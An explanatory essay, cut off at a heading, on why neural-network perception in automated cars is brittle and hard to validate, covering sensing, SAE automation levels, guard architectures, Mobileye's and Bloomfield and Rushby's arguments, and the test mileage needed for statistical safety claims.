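# Brittle perception in automated driving and how it could be validated

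## What an automated car must perceive, and what conditional automation assumes

An automated car uses computers to steer, brake and accelerate over long stretches without a person's input. To do this, the computers need current information about where the lanes run, which objects are nearby, what those objects are and how they move. The sensors and software that produce this information make up the car's perception system. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, do most of the recognition. They do well on average but sometimes fail on scenes that a person would understand at a glance.

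The danger of such a failure depends on what the person behind the wheel is doing. A driver who is watching the road can brake. But some systems let the driver read or watch a film, and if the car does not detect its own failure, nobody is paying attention to the road to correct it.

### One truck, from sensor to brake

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 130 km/h towards a truck that has broken down in its motorway lane. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, has allowed speeds up to this limit since January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an entry in a database of vehicle rules. The car covers 36 metres every second. Under hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 109 metres to stop, and half a second of processing delay adds another 18. The car must therefore perceive the truck at least 127 metres ahead, and much earlier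 if it is to brake gently. Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, limits a car's speed to one at which it can stop within its perception distance.

A camera records color and brightness but doesn't measure distance. At 200 metres, the back of a truck is roughly 40 pixels wide in an image 3,840 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, but few of those points fall on distant objects. Radar measures distance and closing speed well, even in fog, but gives only a coarse idea of shape. This makes a stopped truck hard to distinguish from bridges, sign gantries and guard rails, because the car approaches all of them at its own speed. A car that braked for every such echo would brake needlessly for bridges.

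The next step is detection, in which a neural network turns the camera image into a list of boxes, each with a class ("truck", "pedestrian") and a score between 0 and 1. Software then drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also discards more real objects.

A single image contains no motion, so a tracking program links the boxes over time. It predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame, matches the new boxes to the predictions and updates position and speed. To filter out one-frame errors, a tracker commonly waits for several matching detections before it accepts a new object. At 20 frames per second, a wait of five frames takes a quarter of a second, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 9 metres.

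Fusion combines data from the sensors, before tracking in some designs and after it in others. The camera identifies an object as a truck, lidar measures its distance, and radar measures its speed. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at the supplier Bosch, lists fusion among the remedies for the errors of a single network. But fusion needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If the camera network reports an empty lane, the rule may dismiss a correct radar echo as a reflection from a bridge.

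The result is the local model, the car's current description of nearby road, objects and people. The truck should now be in it, with a class, a size, a position in this lane and a speed of zero. Here, "scene understanding" means a correct local model, including which objects matter for driving. The planning software uses only the local model to predict what other road users will do, choose a path and send commands to the brakes and steering. If the truck is missing from the model, the planning software will hold 130 km/h even though it is working correctly.

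Newer systems merge some or all of these steps. An end-to-end network takes in sensor data and directly outputs a path or driving commands, and training adjusts the whole network at once. The Chinese news report *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the industry as moving from explicitly programmed assistance to end-to-end models that combine vision, language and action. Some end-to-end networks also produce a list of objects. In others, any information about the truck exists only as internal numbers, so an engineer has no list entry to check against the road and can only observe how the car behaves.

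### Kinds of error

Engineers score perception against ground truth, an independent record of what was in the scene. A *miss* is a real object that the local model lacks, such as a truck standing in a lane that the model shows as clear. A *ghost* is an object in the model that was not in the scene. For example, the car may mistake the echo from a steel bridge for a stationary vehicle and brake hard in front of the traffic behind it.

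The model can also contain the right object with the wrong properties. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate a *wrong class* with electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets. A network will therefore generally label a scooter rider a pedestrian, and a planner may then expect walking pace from someone moving much faster. A *wrong position* would put the broken-down truck two metres to the side, on the hard shoulder, so the lane would appear free. *Flicker* is a detection or class that changes from moment to moment while the object stays the same. If the network finds the truck in one frame and loses it in the next, the tracker may never collect enough matches to accept it.

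Many perception errors do no harm. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new road sign that means stop but was absent from the network's training data. If the network misclassifies it as another sign that also means stop, the car still stops. Their account follows ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even though no part is broken. In the standard's terms, a triggering condition (here, the new sign) activates a weakness in the network, which produces a wrong output that may or may not make the car behave hazardously. A simple count of errors is therefore a poor measure of danger, because missing one truck in the lane matters more than missing a thousand cars in a car park beyond the guard rail.

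### Brittleness

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her driving examples are ordinary: snow covering part of a lane marking, a branch hiding part of a traffic sign, and a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash. A person fills in the rest of the line or sign from experience, but even a small change in the scene can make a brittle network miss or misidentify what is there.

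The cause lies in how the networks learn. People label many images, and the network produces its own labels for them. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's labels are from the human ones, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. After many rounds, the network reproduces the labels on the training images and on images like them. This process never includes a definition of a truck. If nearly all the trucks in the training images show a tall pale rectangle above dark wheels, that pattern is enough for a low loss, and a flatbed with an odd load, seen at a slant against a low sun, may lack it. Cummings describes what the network learns as clusters of edges that belong together under a label. This is simplified, since deep networks also learn many features other than edges, but the same argument applies to any feature that merely happens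 to go with the label.

Averaging makes this worse for rare scenes. In safety engineering, risk is how often a situation occurs (exposure) multiplied by how bad the outcome is (severity). Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training gives every example the same weight. Stopped trucks are rare in motorway recordings, so a network can do badly on them and still have an excellent average score. Developers can give such scenes extra weight or add more of them to the training data, but only if they have thought of them. Cummings doubts that this patching can keep up, because every new sensor or condition requires new data.

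The threshold in the detection step helps explain why the failures are abrupt. If the threshold is 0.5 and glare lowers the truck's score from 0.55 to 0.45, the truck drops out of the list. A small change in the network's internal response has then changed the local model from "truck" to "clear road".

Cummings also makes the stronger claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks the top-down reasoning people use to fill such gaps. This is the most dated part of her article, which she wrote in 2021, before there were driving models that combine vision and language. Her description of brittleness does not depend on this claim.

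### Who drives and who watches

The usual terms for how a car and a person divide the work of driving come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself wherever a person reasonably could), of which the middle three matter here.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
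|---|---|---|---|
| Steers, brakes, accelerates | car | car | car |
| Watches the road | driver | car | car |
| Checks that the automation is working | driver | car | car |
| Acts when the automation fails or reaches its limits | driver | driver, after a request from the car | car |

Levels 2 to 4 apply within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. SAE International's examples include motorways with slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. A Level 3 system must refuse to start outside its ODD and, while driving, must detect for itself when it is about to leave it. If the lane lines fade briefly, the car may rely on a map or follow the vehicle in front, but it must hand control back to the driver if they stay faded.

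In Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all of the driving inside the ODD, including monitoring the road. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must still be able to notice an alert. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without watching it. When the car detects a fault or the end of its ODD, it issues a takeover request ("request to intervene" in the standard), a signal that the driver must resume driving. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready.

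If nobody responds, the car may carry out a minimal risk maneuver, bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. SAE International does not require this of every Level 3 system, and it calls a stop in lane after an unanswered request a "failure mitigation strategy" instead. UN Regulation 157, in the text hosted by the automotive data firm MarkLines, does require that the system be able to stop if the driver does not respond. Draft UN guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly in the lane, where on a motorway the car would be an obstacle to other traffic, like the broken-down truck.

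At Level 4, the car must always be able to reach a safe state without help, and the person is a passenger. At Level 2, the driver supervises throughout and is supposed to catch the error if the car misses a truck. 凤凰网 reported in August 2026 that several carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 in favor of Level 2, though General Motors still plans an eyes-off system for a 2028 model (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

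The manufacturer assigns the automation level, and no test measures it. "Level 3" describes what the driver and the car are each supposed to do, but doesn't indicate how often the car's perception fails.

### What Level 3 assumes about perception

Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, a presentation of work by six large carmakers, concludes that Level 3 sensing must do everything Level 4 and 5 sensing does except find a safe place to stop, even though a person is there as backup. In one of the presentation's examples, a traffic-jam system meets a disabled vehicle, which is outside its operational design domain (ODD). At Level 2 the system need not recognize the vehicle, because the driver is watching. At Level 3 the driver is not watching, so the system must recognize in time that it is reaching its limits and alert the driver. Narrowing the ODD to exclude stopped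 vehicles therefore does not remove the need to detect them, because the car must still detect them in order to ask for help.

Level 3 thus assumes that perception rarely fails within the ODD, and that when it does fail, the car detects the failure early enough for a person to take over. If perception fails dangerously λ times per hour, and the car detects a fraction *d* of these failures in time, then silent failures, the ones that trigger no request, occur at a rate of λ(1 − *d*) per hour. In a hypothetical example, one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, with nine out of ten detected in time, gives one silent failure per 100,000 hours. A developer can lower this rate by improving either λ or *d*, but has to know both to calculate it.

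Brittleness casts doubt on the first assumption, because a car can be well inside its ODD and still face an image unlike anything in its training data. People describe an ODD in words, such as "motorway, daylight, dry", but the network receives pixels, and those three words cover a practically unlimited range of pixel patterns. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that nobody can specify an ODD at the level of pixels.

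The second assumption is most plausible when a part breaks. In one of SAE International's examples, a radar fails, and the car issues a takeover request and slows down while it waits for the driver. The car can detect a dead radar from missing or implausible signals. But when a working camera and a working network return "clear road", the car's internal signals can look the same whether or not the road is clear. The driver may not notice the error either. SAE International expects a Level 3 driver to respond to an evident vehicle failure such as a burst tire, which anyone in the seat can feel, but the driver can't feel that an entry is missing from the local model.

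Even when the car detects a problem, the driver may not have enough time to take over. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself, and at a steady 130 km/h the car travels 361 metres in that time. A truck that first appears in the local model at 200 metres is only five and a half seconds away. A takeover request therefore suits a limit that the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, but for a sudden obstacle the car's own perception and brakes have to be good enough.

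### Verification and validation

Before engineers release a safety-critical system, they verify that it meets its specification and validate that it is fit for its real use, which includes checking whether the specification was right. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, developers check each design step against its requirements and then validate the finished vehicle.

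Czarnecki offers a sample requirement for perception: under ODD conditions, detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, a position error of at most half a metre and a probability of a miss of at most one in a billion. The miss probability needs a unit, such as per pedestrian, per frame or per hour, before anyone can test it. "Pedestrian" is harder to specify, because the network's only definition is its set of labeled examples, and the people who label them disagree about cases such as someone pushing a bicycle. Czarnecki lists the lack of a complete specification as one of two basic obstacles to assuring learned components. The other is that engineers cannot inspect them as they would ordinary code.

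Meeting the requirement on a test set would verify a network against those images, but validation would still have to show that the images resemble the roads where the car will drive, and that 10 metres is far enough at the speeds it will reach. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which contain a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to Abrecht and colleagues' summary, ISO 21448 also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep checking that estimate once the cars are on the road.

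## Whether a neural network's reading of a scene can be checked: the theoretical arguments

Validating a perception network would be less urgent if another part of the car could check its output during the drive. Engineers already handle other unreliable components this way, by adding a guard, a separate component that checks the main system's actions and overrides the unsafe ones. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a guard can check a car's driving decisions, but that nothing comparable can check the local model behind those decisions.

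### Checking an action against the local model

To choose an action, a car needs both its local model and a description of how things on the road behave, including braking, tire friction and human reaction times. Bloomfield and Rushby call this description a domain model. The planning software combines the two models to predict what will happen next.

A guard can repeat that calculation independently. Suppose the planner proposes to hold 130 km/h while the local model contains a stationary truck 180 metres ahead. The car needs 127 metres to stop, so it has 53 metres left, or about a second and a half, before it must brake hard. If the planner has not acted by then, the guard brakes. The guard is a short program that uses known physics, so engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. It works equally well whether a neural network or hand-written code produced the plan.

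But if the truck is missing from the local model, the guard does the same sum for an empty lane and lets the plan through. Someone therefore has to justify trust in the local model, and Bloomfield and Rushby find that the usual methods fail:

- Verification needs a complete specification, and perception doesn't have one.
- Design review needs engineers who understand how the component works. A trained network has millions or billions of weights. Researchers have linked some clusters of artificial neurons to recognizable concepts, but this is still far from the understanding that a review requires.
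- A check during the drive needs independent knowledge of the scene. Any other device on board that could report whether a truck is there would itself be a perception system.
- Testing alone cannot fill the gap, because the failures that matter are too rare for any feasible number of test hours.

A safety system can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace without a neural network having to interpret anything. It gets the drone's position from a conventional navigation system and steers the drone back if it strays. A shuttle bus on its own isolated track is similar. But a car on an open road has to recognize other people's vehicles, and no instrument identifies those directly.

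The argument is about how much confidence anyone can justify in a network, which may be too little even if the network perceives very well. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak if it supports a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest at one in a million and strong at one in a billion, and they hold that fatal accidents in cars call for strong assurance. In their approach, the dependability perspective, designers assume that the learned component will sometimes fail and design the rest of the system to contain the failure. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to justify confidence in the network itself through careful training, analysis and testing. They expect real systems to combine the two.

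### No written rule for "pedestrian"

Anyone can check a requirement such as "apply full brake pressure within 0.2 seconds of the command". "Detect pedestrians" is harder to check because it needs a rule for what counts as a pedestrian, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suspect that no complete rule exists. "An upright human figure on two legs" excludes wheelchair users and crouching children but includes shop mannequins. "A person who is not in a vehicle" is better, but only for a reader who already knows what a person is, so nobody can turn it into a test on pixels.

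In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) conclude that a network trained only on object images can never be perfectly accurate, however many examples it gets, because some categories aren't defined by appearance. A cyclist, for example, is someone who rides on wheels and propels themselves by effort, however they look. Most cyclists look alike, so the network handles them well. But it may miss a cyclist on a recumbent cycle, who looks unusual, or mistake someone walking beside a bicycle for a cyclist.

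They raise an objection to that conclusion themselves. A person who works out that an odd vehicle is a bicycle also has only visual evidence. They reply that the person can draw on knowledge of almost anything, such as flowers tied to the frame, and that a single classifier cannot learn every such combination. This argument is about scale, and it is weaker against newer driving models that learn from text as well as images. But even with a better network, engineers still have no rule to verify it against.

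ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify each component completely and trace its behavior back to the hazards it must prevent. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) states that perception cannot be fully specified and so cannot be fully verified, and that testing it is in general incomplete. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that the training set cannot serve as the specification, because training makes the network agree with those examples, and that agreement is no evidence of how it behaves on others. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from ISO 21448 of a failure that a test set of people walking would not expose. In it, detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder for moving faster than the pedestrians in the training data.

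Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications where complete ones are impossible. If every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, software can discard any "pedestrian" above that height. This rule removes some false detections but doesn't help with missed ones, because a pedestrian the network overlooks produces no bounding box to measure.

### Robustness and accuracy

Some researchers try to prove mathematically that a network is robust, meaning that small changes to its input don't change its output. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* and a tolerance ε, the property is

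*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than ε.

The work responds to adversarial examples, images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Small stickers on a real traffic sign can also change the answer. A proof would rule out such sudden changes in the answer near the images it covers.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that robustness "is not the topic we really care about". The reason is in the formula, which compares one output of the network with another and not with what was on the road. A program that answered "clear road" to every image would therefore be perfectly robust. If a network reports "clear road" for an image of a stopped truck, a proof of robustness guarantees that it will also report "clear road" for every similar image.

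Too much robustness can do harm. With the camera described earlier, a pedestrian half a metre wide at 200 metres is about eight pixels wide in the image. At dusk those pixels may hardly differ from the background. If the tolerance is larger than that difference, a robust network must give the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

The proof methods also don't yet work on networks as large as those used in automated driving. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that the methods had scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to a self-driving car's object detector. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still reports severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large models.

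### Guards and the cardboard box

If the network is hard to verify, the system around it has to limit the harm its errors can cause. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements of guards, and one of their examples helps show how they differ. In it, the main perception network classifies an object in the lane ahead as a cardboard box, and the planner prepares to drive over it.

With no guard, everything depends on that classification. If the object is a concrete block, the car hits it.

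A guard that uses the main local model protects against bad planning, such as following too closely. But it works from the same entry, "cardboard box", so nothing triggers it to intervene. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance formulas from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, has this limit when it uses the main model. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, acknowledges that RSS can ensure safe operation only if perception is error-free, and that comprehensive safety solutions for perception "are still missing".

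The next option is a guard with its own learned perception, using separate sensors or a separately trained network. Its local model can be simpler than the main one, because it can keep the car a safe distance from every solid object, including the cardboard box, without classifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitive that a simpler model would be more reliable, but they know of no convincing way to show it. The two models will also sometimes disagree, which causes false alarms, and merging them brings back the problem of fusion, which contributed to the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The two networks may also fail at the same time, since some scenes are hard for both. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and nobody can confirm independence at the level that strong assurance requires.

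A simple emergency brake doesn't use learned perception. It might consist of a radar, a few physics equations and a connection to the brakes, and engineers can assure it by conventional means. But it would register the cardboard box as an unclassified obstruction at close range and brake as hard as it could, even with a truck behind. It also protects only against forward collisions, whereas one US study sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories. And it constrains the main system, which must avoid some safe maneuvers because they might set off the brake.

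Bloomfield and Rushby favor a layered design. The main system drives, a safety system with its own learned perception monitors for trouble, and the assured brake backs up both. If the safety system detects an obstruction early, it has the car change lanes "just in case", so the emergency brake never fires. Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement, in which a limiting system usually brings the plant back within bounds before the shutdown system has to act. Weak evidence can be enough for the middle layer because it only has to make emergency braking tolerably rare, not guarantee safety.

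| | Planner errs, local model is correct | Main perception misses an object | All learned perception misses the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | no protection | no protection | no protection |
| Guard on the main local model | protection | no protection | no protection |
| Guard with its own learned perception | protection | protection if the second network detects the object | no protection |
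| Simple emergency brake | late braking, forward collisions only | late braking, forward collisions only | late braking, forward collisions only |
| All layers | protection | usually an early, gentle response | late braking, forward collisions only |

Another design is the Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme described by Mobileye (2024), in which a primary system proposes a path, a guardian judges whether the path is valid, and a fallback supplies another if it is not. Mobileye argues for this scheme because a majority vote among three systems works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, but not for the shape of a lane, on which all three may differ. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the idea within perception. Several AI models feed a voting mechanism, and a deterministic path without AI serves as the fallback. How much protection this fallback gives depends on how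 much a conventional program can recognize, and neural networks took over perception because conventional programs recognized too little.

### Micro-ODDs

A single emergency brake for all roads has to compromise between braking too often and braking too late. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building several guards instead, each for a micro-ODD, a set of conditions narrow enough that engineers can assure one guard for it. In dense traffic, the guard could be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On an open motorway, it could be a camera that looks further ahead, uses conventional image processing instead of a neural network, and reduces speed gently. A selector would detect the current micro-ODD and switch on the matching guard.

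The selector also has to perceive something, but its task is much easier than the main network's. A map and the car's own speed would provide much of the information needed to tell a traffic jam from an open motorway. In their workshop paper *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning, but in their revised report they consider it conceivable that it would not.

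The guards are the harder part. The workshop paper's example of a micro-ODD is forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph (about 129 km/h). At nearly that speed, a guard has to recognize the broken-down truck from well over 100 metres away, and a radar guard again has to distinguish it from a bridge. Better sensors may make this easier, but Bloomfield and Rushby offer micro-ODDs as a design idea and give no false-alarm rates for a working guard. A working guard would be valuable at Level 3 because it would turn a silent failure into an abrupt stop without needing the driver.

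### Perception by prediction

Ordinary perception networks work backwards from effect to cause. A truck produces a pattern of pixels, and the network infers the truck from the pattern. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the car also work forwards, using its local model to predict what its sensors should register next, comparing the prediction with the actual readings, and adjusting the model to reduce the difference. Engineers have long used one such method, the Kalman filter, to track simple quantities such as position. Many researchers believe that human perception also works this way, a theory called predictive processing.

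The underlying rule is Bayes' theorem. For a local model *m* and sensor data *s*,

P(*m* | *s*) ∝ P(*s* | *m*) × P(*m*).

The left side is how probable the model is after the new data. On the right, P(*s* | *m*) measures how well the model predicted the data, and P(*m*) measures how plausible the model was beforehand, given everything the car had already registered. A momentary glitch therefore cannot easily make the car conclude that a truck it has been tracking for five seconds is gone.

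As long as prediction errors stay small, a fast process keeps the local model up to date. A large error, which the theory calls a surprise, starts a slower process that draws on more knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example based on a 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan. A car is tracking a vehicle some way ahead when that vehicle suddenly disappears from the sensor data. Vehicles do not vanish, so the slower process generates the hypothesis that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white truck against pale clouds. It adds the truck to the model, and the planner can then change lanes.

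This gives the car its own error signal, which is necessary for a takeover request. But the signal measures disagreement between the model and the sensors, and the two can agree while both are wrong about the road. In the Taiwan example without the vehicle ahead, the model, which lacks the truck, would predict pale pixels where the sky should be, and the camera would record pale pixels, so there would be no error signal. A lidar or radar could still reveal the truck through an unexpected echo, so the method is most useful with several kinds of sensor and with objects already in the car's model.

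Salay and Czarnecki's design similarly depends on the network's own confidence. A fast network classifies each object, and a slower reasoning program steps in only when the network's confidence is low and there is time, so it never checks an object that the network confidently misclassifies. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only weak assurance for the learned parts and modest confidence in the architecture around them, and they still rely on an assured emergency brake.

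### The case for trusting the network

Supporters of the trustworthiness view reply that engineers can adapt the traditional process to learned components. Developers would identify the hazards, write requirements for perception, specify what data those requirements call for, and train and test the network on data that meet the specification. Salay and colleagues, who raised the specification problem, also outline this answer. "Identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement at the top level, and developers can trace it to a hazard. They cannot list every pedestrian, but they can measure coverage, meaning how much of the relevant variety the data contain. *PCICF* reports that ISO 8800, a standard on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, mentions diversity in size, age and pose.

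Another argument draws on driving licences. Licensing authorities don't test human eyesight against a written rule for what counts as a pedestrian, and Salay and Czarnecki note that society accepts the perception of a mature, unimpaired driver as good enough. But an examiner can assume that the candidate knows what a pedestrian is, whereas it is disputed whether a network has learned the concept. Measuring a dataset's coverage has a similar weakness, because developers can only measure variety along the dimensions they have listed. A dataset with pedestrians of every size, age and pose could still contain no skateboarders.

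A network can also pass some of its uncertainty to the planner instead of reporting only a single label. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a person walking a bicycle, to whom a network assigns a probability of 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car. The most probable label, cyclist, is wrong. If the network passes on the set {cyclist, pedestrian} and the planner chooses an action that is safe for both, the action will be safe at least 95 percent of the time. That is still far short of one failure in a billion, and the guarantee holds only if the network has detected an object in the first place and its probabilities match real frequencies, which is hardest to establish for unfamiliar scenes.

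Mobileye makes the most direct case that perception can be checked. It argues that perception has "a clear ground truth" because either there is a car ahead or there isn't, and two people will give the same answer. Engineers can therefore count a perception system's errors. Driving policy, the choice of what to do next, has no such standard because two sensible people may disagree about whether to yield at a junction. Mobileye concludes that regulators should set an acceptable mean time between perception failures, while formal rules such as RSS govern driving policy. It does not consider a good failure rate enough on its own, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, also ask companies to eliminate unreasonable risk and to be open about where they draw the line.

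Much of this is compatible with Bloomfield and Rushby, because the two sides are mostly discussing perception at different times. Mobileye's ground truth becomes available after the drive. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz explain in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that software can label recordings more easily than it can perceive live, because "the future is known". A truck that was a smudge at 200 metres is unmistakable at 20 metres, and the software can apply the label to the earlier frames. It can also use expensive sensors and as much computing time as it needs. Recordings can therefore help to estimate λ, the rate of dangerous perception failures, but they don't give the car a way to detect a failure while it is happening, because the car doesn't yet have the later frames.

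Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with Mobileye about the quality of labels produced by software. They point out that developers often use another AI system to label their huge training sets, and they deny that the results count as high-quality data. Mobileye's reply is persuasive for an object that the car eventually passes at close range, because the labeling software then has much better evidence than the driving software had. It is less persuasive for an unusual object that both programs misread even from nearby, and brittleness matters most in those cases.

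Mobileye's ground truth is clearest for the simplest questions. People agree on whether there is a car ahead, but they may disagree on whether the pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross. Bloomfield and Rushby count such intentions as part of the local model, whereas Mobileye assigns much of this to driving policy. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said in January 2026 that driving is "not just a geometric perception problem" but also one of making decisions in a social environment, as Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The company defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, but whether a miss leads to a crash also depends on what the car and everyone around it do next.

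### Explicit scene models

To make the network's output easier to check, recent proposals require an explicit, symbolic description of the scene, such as "stationary truck in this lane", instead of internal numbers. Zheng and colleagues, who call this a symbolic world model, want each entry to include its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds, and want the system to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. GM's *Compound AI* describes a related compromise for carmakers that want end-to-end training, in which the whole network is trained together but parts of it also produce tracks and maps that people can read.

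Once the scene is represented explicitly, software can check it against rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys methods that build traffic rules and physical laws into a network's training. One method gives each detected object several labels, such as "car" and "turning", and requires the combination to satisfy logical constraints. A program can likewise reject a scene in which two vehicles occupy the same space, or flag a tracked truck that vanishes between frames. Such checks would catch much of the flicker that ordinary tracking misses.

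A description of a scene can be consistent and still be false. If the network misses a truck, a consistency check would not catch the error, because an empty lane violates no law of physics or traffic. Zheng and colleagues accept that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions "inevitably propagate into symbolic abstractions", and they warn against treating the symbols as ground truth. Reporting "unknown" helps only when the system has some signal that its reading is unreliable.

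*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to avoid building a new detector for every concept in a rule by stating rules directly in terms of embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a network encodes sensor data. Its example rule is that a robot's gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. The monitor can check the order of events rigorously, but its result is correct only if the numbers that stand for "holding" occur when the gripper is holding something.

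Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, propose that the car represent unlikely possibilities whenever they could change its decision, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van. The car can then slow down for some hazards it has not detected, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard the model cannot represent.

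An explicit scene model lists the objects in a scene. Conventional software can check driving plans against this list and find contradictions that would stay hidden in an end-to-end network. But a neural network still has to produce the list from pixels, and no rule about the listed objects can show that the list is complete, so the validation problem mostly shifts to that step. Engineers can measure errors in that step by comparing the list with recordings of the same road and counting the trucks it left out.

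## How much testing an operational domain would need

Comparing a car's perception with recordings and counting the errors works well for failures that happen every few miles. But fatal failures are so rare that a test fleet may drive for years without one, and the developer then has to decide how much evidence of safety those years provide.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of failing in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The standard test looks for the value of *p* at which such a long clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

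(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean miles, a tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the car fails at most once in 1,000 miles. The rule works equally well for hours, or for encounters with pedestrians, as long as the trials are independent.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers, who then had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10, which brings the distance to 272 million miles. A single death during the test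 would raise it to about 431 million. Strictly, the test should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. Fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, so the true distance is slightly longer.

The table shows how the required distance grows as the claim becomes more demanding, for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. The first two rows are from Kalra and Paddock, and the others are calculated from the 2025 rate.

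| Claim, at 95% confidence and with no failures | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| At most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 1 month |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| No more deaths than human drivers | 272 million | 12 years |
| A tenth as many deaths | 2.7 billion | 124 years |
| A hundredth as many deaths | 27 billion | 1,240 years |

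The lower rows matter because the public may not accept a car that is only as safe as the average driver. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said of German road deaths that "a ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough".

The right benchmark also depends on the ODD. Kalra and Paddock used the rate for all roads because they were considering a car that could drive anywhere. A motorway system should be compared with people driving on motorways, who have fewer fatal crashes per mile. Halving the benchmark rate doubles the test distance needed. The benchmark also changes over time. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, projects 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

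Kalra and Paddock also calculated that showing a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rest on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. It also does little to weaken the 5 billion figure, because a car that safe would still cause about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

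Testing could support more modest claims. The earlier hypothetical car had one dangerous perception failure per 10,000 hours. Supporting that claim takes 30,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 cars could drive in under two weeks. Supporting the claim of one silent failure per 100,000 hours would take them about four months. But the testers would need ground truth for the whole distance, because by definition the car doesn't report a silent failure. Both rates are also far above the one in a billion that Bloomfield and Rushby want for fatal accidents.

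### Starting with some confidence

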